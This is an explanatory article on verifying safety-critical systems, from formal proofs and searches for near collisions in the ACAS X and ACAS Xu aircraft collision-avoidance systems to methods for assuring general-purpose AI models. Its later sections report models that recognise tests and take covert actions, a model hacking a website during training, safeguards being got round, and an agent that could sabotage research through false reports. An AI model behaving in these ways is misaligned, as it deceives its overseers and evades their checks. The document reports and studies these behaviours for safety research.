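In another conflict, both aircraft were descending, the one equipped with ACAS X at 2,000 feet per minute and the intruder, 300 feet above it, at 3,000. ACAS X advised the pilot to maintain the descent. The researchers assumed that the pilot would respond after five seconds and could follow a correction only after seven. By then, no advice to descend could guarantee separation, because even the strongest requires only 2,500 feet per minute. Advice to climb could not guarantee it either, though it would have if given at the start.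 A simulation could have shown that ACAS X failed in this encounter, but it would have tried only the corrections that ACAS X issued, whereas the researchers had to consider every correction to show that none was certain to work.

### An intruder that changes course

These proofs do not cover an intruder that manoeuvres. An aircraft that accelerates downwards at a quarter of gravity for five seconds ends up 100 feet below its predicted position, which uses up the whole vertical margin.

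In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) treated the encounter as a game between two pilots. Each chooses how to accelerate, within limits, and the pilot of the equipped aircraft wins if no near collision ever occurs. The researchers proved that, under stated starting conditions, this pilot has a winning strategy whatever the intruder does. In some of their models the intruder can change its vertical speed, and in one it can turn. Others allow for a second piece of advice after the first.

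A game against the worst possible intruder is a reasonable model even though real pilots do not try to collide. At Überlingen both pilots wanted to avoid a collision, and both descended. The proof still depends on a limit on the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy is certain to escape an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable. It also shows only that a safe manoeuvre exists, not that ACAS X would recommend it. To check that, engineers would have to compare the new conditions with the ACAS X tables, as Jeannin and colleagues did with their own conditions.

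### Neural networks in place of the tables

ACAS Xu is a version for unmanned aircraft that gives advice on turning. The table it used to look up this advice was so large that researchers proposed replacing it with 45 neural networks, which needed about a thousandth of the space. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. The possible advice is no turn, a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second to the left or right, or a strong turn of 3 degrees per second to the left or right.

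In 2017 Guy Katz and his colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier for networks of this type, and used it to prove properties of individual ACAS Xu networks. One property was that the network advises a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The proof covers every combination of inputs within the stated ranges, but only for a single decision. It does not show that the turn comes early enough, or that the advice a second later will not reverse it.

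*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines what happens when the networks steer an aircraft for a whole encounter. The study assumes easy conditions, in which the intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect and the steered aircraft responds to commands immediately.

The researchers worked backwards from the near collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and whether the networks would have given the advice that led to the near collision. It repeated this step until no earlier state was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, it had found a complete flight that ends in a near collision.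 Because the program rounded the networks' inputs to keep the number of cases finite, the researchers then replayed each of these flights without rounding to check that it was real.

They usually found a real near collision in less than a minute. In one case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approached from behind an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second. On their original courses, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. The networks commanded a right turn, and 54 seconds later the aircraft were 254 feet apart.

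Bak and Tran suspect that a jump in one of the networks' inputs, the intruder's bearing, caused another near collision. As the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although these are the same direction. At that moment the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right one.

The researchers could also prove safety for part of the operating range. With the equipped aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the program examined 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no near collisions. This result holds only if the aircraft's software rounds the inputs the same way the program does.

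To see whether random testing would have been enough, Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations with the aircraft at the same height and another 150 million with a height difference that closed during the flight. They chose the starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range. About 17 runs in every 1.5 million ended in a near collision in the first set. The second set averaged 0.07 per 1.5 million, so a batch of that size would have had only about a 7% chance of including one. The equipped aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in the near collisions found by random testing, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

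The networks' developers had tested them in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those simulations included sensor noise and more realistic manoeuvres, so these percentages do not apply directly to the developers' tests. The networks were also an early research prototype, not the fielded system, so Bak and Tran's results are evidence about the prototype and the methods researchers had used to check it.

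### Which method found which fault

| Fault | Who or what found it | Why another method would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reversals in 21 seconds | Simulations that experts examined one by one | The optimiser had no reason to avoid reversals that cost little, and the safety theorems set no limit on them |
| "Do not climb" leads to a near collision | Both simulation and the comparison with the safe regions | The decision process accepts some risk in exchange for fewer alerts |
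| "Maintain descent" leaves no guaranteed way out | Comparison with the safe regions | A simulation tries only the corrections that ACAS X issues |
| Networks turn an aircraft into an intruder's path | Backward search from near collisions | The properties proved with Reluplex concern single decisions |
| Near collision at 964 feet per second | Backward search from near collisions | Random runs almost never start from the necessary combination of speeds, positions and timing |

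Some of these limits come from what researchers chose to check. A formal specification could forbid a second reversal, for example, and Katz and his colleagues could have verified more properties of each network. But however many properties of single decisions they verified, they could not have ruled out the turn into the intruder's path without a model of how the aircraft move.

The methods used by Jeannin and colleagues and by Bak and Tran treat rare and common encounters alike, so they cannot estimate how often a fault would matter in real traffic. The risk ratio weights encounters by how common they are, but Bak and Tran point out that a system can score well on it and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

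## Can either approach assure general-purpose AI models?

The designers of ACAS X could use two distances between aircraft to define the failure they wanted to prevent. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no single task and no comparable definition of failure. It may write software for one user and answer a medical question for another. If its developers give it tools, it can also run programs and send messages. Whether an answer does harm may depend on what somebody does with it weeks later.

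### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend formal methods to such systems. They argue that AI systems at least as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear plants should meet standards at least as strict, and that tests alone cannot show that they do. Developers would have to provide a quantitative guarantee, which they would build from three components:

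- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a sound limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The braking vehicle had all three on a small scale, in its equations of motion, the rule that *d* must never become negative, and the half-page proof. For general-purpose systems, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

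| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A probabilistic model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws, or no model because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | Human judges' impressions, or an instruction in ordinary language that an AI system interprets | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties, or formal rules in which a neural network recognises some of the concepts | A complete description of what people want in every context |
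| Verifier (0 to 10) | Improvised or standard tests | An automated search that would eventually cover every input if it ran for ever | A sound limit on the probability of failure, ideally with a proof short enough for people to check |

They think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 is a search that engineers can stop at any time and still know how much remains unchecked. Developers can mix levels, modeling a sensor precisely and the people nearby much more loosely. They might specify only a range of possible actions for a person and have the verifier check them all, much as Cleaveland and colleagues did with the intruding aircraft.

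The AI system can remain a black box. In one arrangement, it proposes a plan or program along with a proof that the proposal is safe. A small, trusted gatekeeper lets the proposal through only if the proof is valid. This resembles the Simplex design, except that the gatekeeper checks a proof instead of a stopping distance.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple rule for how far to trust such a proof. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

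(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

Suppose *ε* is 1 in 10,000. A proof that covers 1,000 steps then holds with a probability of at least 90%, but for a proof that covers 10,000 steps, this lower bound falls to 37%. To reach 99% over 10,000 steps, *ε* would have to be about one in a million. Developers would have to estimate *ε* by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, so the guarantee would depend on inductive evidence as well as the proof.

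### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argued that formal guarantees would not protect people from the main near-term threats from AI. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal faults, but the check did not cover the landing itself. According to the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

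Most of his objections concern the world model. He argues that to prove a DNA sequence is harmless, engineers would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell of two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect model of the body would need data on the body's starting state. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

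Dickson also doubts that buyers could check a proof about a physical product. They could confirm that each step is valid, but they would still need to know that the machine they bought has the same circuits as the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes. A chatbot user cannot inspect the machine. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with modelling and measurement.

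One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could give it a list of forbidden sequences and prove that its control software rejects every order that matches the list. The proof would not require simulating a body, but it would not protect against a new pathogen missing from the list, and somebody would still have to inspect the machine.

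Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gave the usual answer to the halting problem in the discussion of Dickson's post, that engineers can design systems whose safety they can prove. He added that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. His priority was to protect software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI systems.

Another participant accepted that engineers can prove what a program does, but not that they can prove it will never harm anything else. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet, and the series triggers a bug that nobody knows about. A proof that ruled this out would need a description of every such bug in every system the program might contact.

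Knowing the basic laws of physics does not remove this difficulty. One participant argued that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict in detail how it freezes under pressure. Engineers usually fill such gaps with measurements, so even a world model based on physics would depend partly on experiments.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answered that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a system planning one harmful act needs to predict only the consequences of that act, while a verifier has to cover every act that the specification forbids. Their stronger answer is that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and engineers who write a world model have to state theirs.

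In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds largely agrees with Dickson about biology, but he supports using AI to produce verified software. He does not consider this a substitute for work on AI safety.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human capability.

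A variant of the program in Turing's proof illustrates the conflict. The program sends the AI system a question about whether the program will stop, then does the opposite of what the system predicts. If the system declines to answer, the program stops. A safe system has to decline, because either prediction would be false. People who trust the system can therefore conclude that the program stops, but the system cannot state that conclusion without making it false. The conflict arises because the definition requires the system to match people on every question. A system could still be safe and more capable than people at nearly everything they need.

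### Safeguarded AI

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop tools for this approach. Dalrymple was its first director and is now its technical adviser. The original plan, published in 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

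ARIA has since cancelled the programme's £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs.

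ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the main application. Nora Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027.

By early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA had announced no finished demonstration from these projects. In a call for further teams, ARIA asks them to work in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each verified system.

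Ammann's main evidence that the approach can work comes from HACMS, an earlier American programme. Verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a piloted helicopter. People did most of the proof work, so HACMS does not show whether AI can reduce that work enough to make such proofs practical for much larger systems. Galois, a formal methods company, is using ARIA funding to develop test problems that measure how well AI systems can reason formally about code.

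ARIA attributes its changes to rapid progress in AI, not to Dickson's objections, but it has moved from physical systems to software, where he expected formal verification to be most useful. Ammann also treats one of Dickson's objections as an open problem, since someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. The programme may produce much safer software, but it no longer aims to show within its lifetime that a gatekeeper can make a general-purpose model safe to use in the physical world.

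### Evaluations and staged release

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, currently rely mainly on experiments. They run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, and often release models in stages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the policies it compared call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions under which a company would halt development or deployment because its safeguards were insufficient.

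The thresholds concern risk, not the best possible safety. Anthropic's 2023 framework, for example, placed a model at its third safety level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework, which sets its capability thresholds, remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. Different experiments support different claims:

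| Experiment | What developers want to show | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Test of dangerous capabilities | The model is not capable enough to cross a stated risk threshold | The testers drew out everything the model can do |
| Attack on the safeguards | People cannot get dangerous help without more effort than the developer considers acceptable | Later attackers will be no more skilful than the testers |
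| Test of behaviour | The model seldom does harmful things that it could do | It behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |
| Staged release | Harm among the current users is low enough to admit more | New users and uses will resemble the earlier ones |

Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence applies to tests of dangerous capabilities, with success and failure reversed. A success shows that the model has an ability, but a failure may mean only that the testers had not found the right instructions or tools.

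The tests may also become too easy. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set. A model that solves nearly every task has a long horizon, but the results barely distinguish 20 hours from 100. If a developer set a safety threshold at 40 hours, these tasks could not reliably show that a capable model was below it.

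Behavioural testing is difficult because general-purpose models are used at such a large scale. By the rule for tests without failures, 30,000 harmless conversations support an upper limit of about one harmful conversation in 10,000. If the model then holds 100 million conversations a day, as many as 10,000 of them could be harmful. Some users also look for weaknesses. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

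Staged release lets developers observe real use before everyone has access. They might start with their own staff, then add selected customers and finally the public. At each stage they can look for failures and withdraw the model if necessary. They cannot fully withdraw it once they have published its parameters, because other people can keep copies. A small release may also miss a rare failure or a form of misuse that takes months to prepare.

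Harm can occur before the first stage. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, and an OpenAI model in training hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Britain plans to spend another £120 million on its AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, but such tests cannot prevent an incident that has already happened in training. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers public releases and some internal use, where it addresses the risk that a model will get round human oversight.

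### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, we also cannot infer that it will behave well in use. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They looked for signs in the model's written reasoning that it regarded the situation as a test. In one experimental training run, this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

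They also trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. For OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they found evidence that a model's awareness of being tested made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and passes 30,000 trials. The trials it recognised provide no evidence about its behaviour in use. If it recognised 20.6% of them, about 23,800 still count, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises only modestly, from 1 to about 1.3 in 10,000. If it recognised 99%, only 300 count, and the limit rises to 1 in 100.

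Developers do not know which of these cases they face, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning. They can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying tasks from actual use. They can also try to detect awareness of the test from the model's internal activity, but they would then need evidence that the detector works.

### Short proofs from a model's internals

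Understanding how a model computes its answers may let researchers prove something about its behavior on inputs they have not tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers, the type of network used in most language models. The transformers' only task was to output the largest number in a short list.

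There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can try them all to find the network's exact accuracy. To find a shorter proof, the researchers used their finding that the network gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight to its output. A proof can therefore group lists by a few features, such as the largest number and the next-largest number, and calculate the worst case for each group. With three such features, there are at most 64³, or 262,144, groups to check.

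Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding led to tighter limits. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the parameters that the explanation did not cover. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of up to 0.01. If the errors are independent and random, they typically add up to no more than about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless their pattern is known.

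In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

These results show that an explanation of a network's internals can support a proof, but both tasks have correct answers that are easy to define. The results also concern average accuracy, and a guarantee of 99.9% accuracy on 16.8 million lists would still allow almost 17,000 wrong answers. For a language model, researchers would first need a formal definition of a harmful answer and a much more complete explanation of how the model works.

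### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Without a proof, researchers can try to estimate how often a model produces an output that is too rare to appear in their tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for doing this on small language models. For several kinds of random input, they estimated how often a model would choose a particular word or word fragment next. They selected outputs with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion samples, but they limited each estimation method to 65,536.

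One method used importance sampling and searched for inputs that make the rare output likely. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and extended it to the extreme scores at which the model would produce the rare output. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

The second method does not need an example of the failure, but it is sensitive to the shape of the distribution. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and the model produces the rare output only when a score is at least five standard deviations above average, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. If the true spread is 10% larger than the estimate, it happens almost ten times as often. If the distribution is not a bell curve, the error could be far larger.

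In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to harmful requests. They estimated the probability that the model would respond harmfully to each request in a test set, then studied how the highest probability grew as they added requests. This trend let them predict the highest probability in sets up to 1,000 times larger, for behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry.

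Their forecasts address the problem of scale, because developers can test thousands of requests and estimate what may happen with millions. This works only if the millions come from the same source as the thousands. If a new way of getting round the safeguards spreads online, users will send requests that the trend does not cover. Wu and Hilton also needed a formal description of how inputs arise, and nobody has one for the questions people ask a chatbot.

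### Safety cases for AI developers

None of these methods alone can show that a frontier model is safe enough, so researchers have proposed combining them in safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have used such cases in the past. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats a system as safe enough if it does not pose unacceptable risk, but somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

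Some developers have adopted parts of this approach. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The evidence for such a case could include evaluations, monitoring and proofs about the software that contains the model.

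*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) applies safety cases to training, when developers have to argue about a model that does not yet exist in its final form. They can test earlier versions, but they have to assume that the model will not gain a dangerous ability between tests. A proof might show that a program inside the training environment can reach the internet only through an approved channel. Developers would still need experiments to find out whether monitors notice misuse of that channel and whether the real computers are set up as the proof assumes.

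*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and other researchers connected with the UK AI Security Institute, relies on both theorems and experiments. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a much less capable judge decides which one wins.

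Debate can help a weak judge because the debaters can narrow a large disagreement to a small one. Suppose one system gives a false total for 1,024 numbers. Its opponent asks for the total of each half. If these add up to the false total, at least one must be false, and the opponent challenges a false one. After ten rounds only one number remains, which the judge can look up. Theorems about debate extend this reasoning to much harder questions and show that, under stated conditions, honesty is a winning strategy.

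A dishonest debater might divide an argument so that neither side can find the faulty part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a version of debate in which an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The theorem requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimated probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion.

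Buhl and colleagues base their case on four claims:

- The agent has become good at debate. Experiments have to support this, including evidence that the agent did not avoid trying strategies that training would have rewarded.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest. The theorems support this, provided that the questions and the human judges meet their conditions.
- The agent does not become much less honest in use. The developers continue to train it on its current work and have to measure whether this is enough.
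- The company can tolerate some errors. This depends on what the agent is allowed to do and how soon people would notice a false result.

The sketch is a research plan, and it lists problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument became convincing. One weakness is that a dishonest agent might not spread its false answers at random. If it answers 10,000 questions and is honest 99% of the time, it gives 100 false answers. The company may tolerate these if each one wastes only a day's work, but a single false answer could persuade the company to switch off a safeguard.
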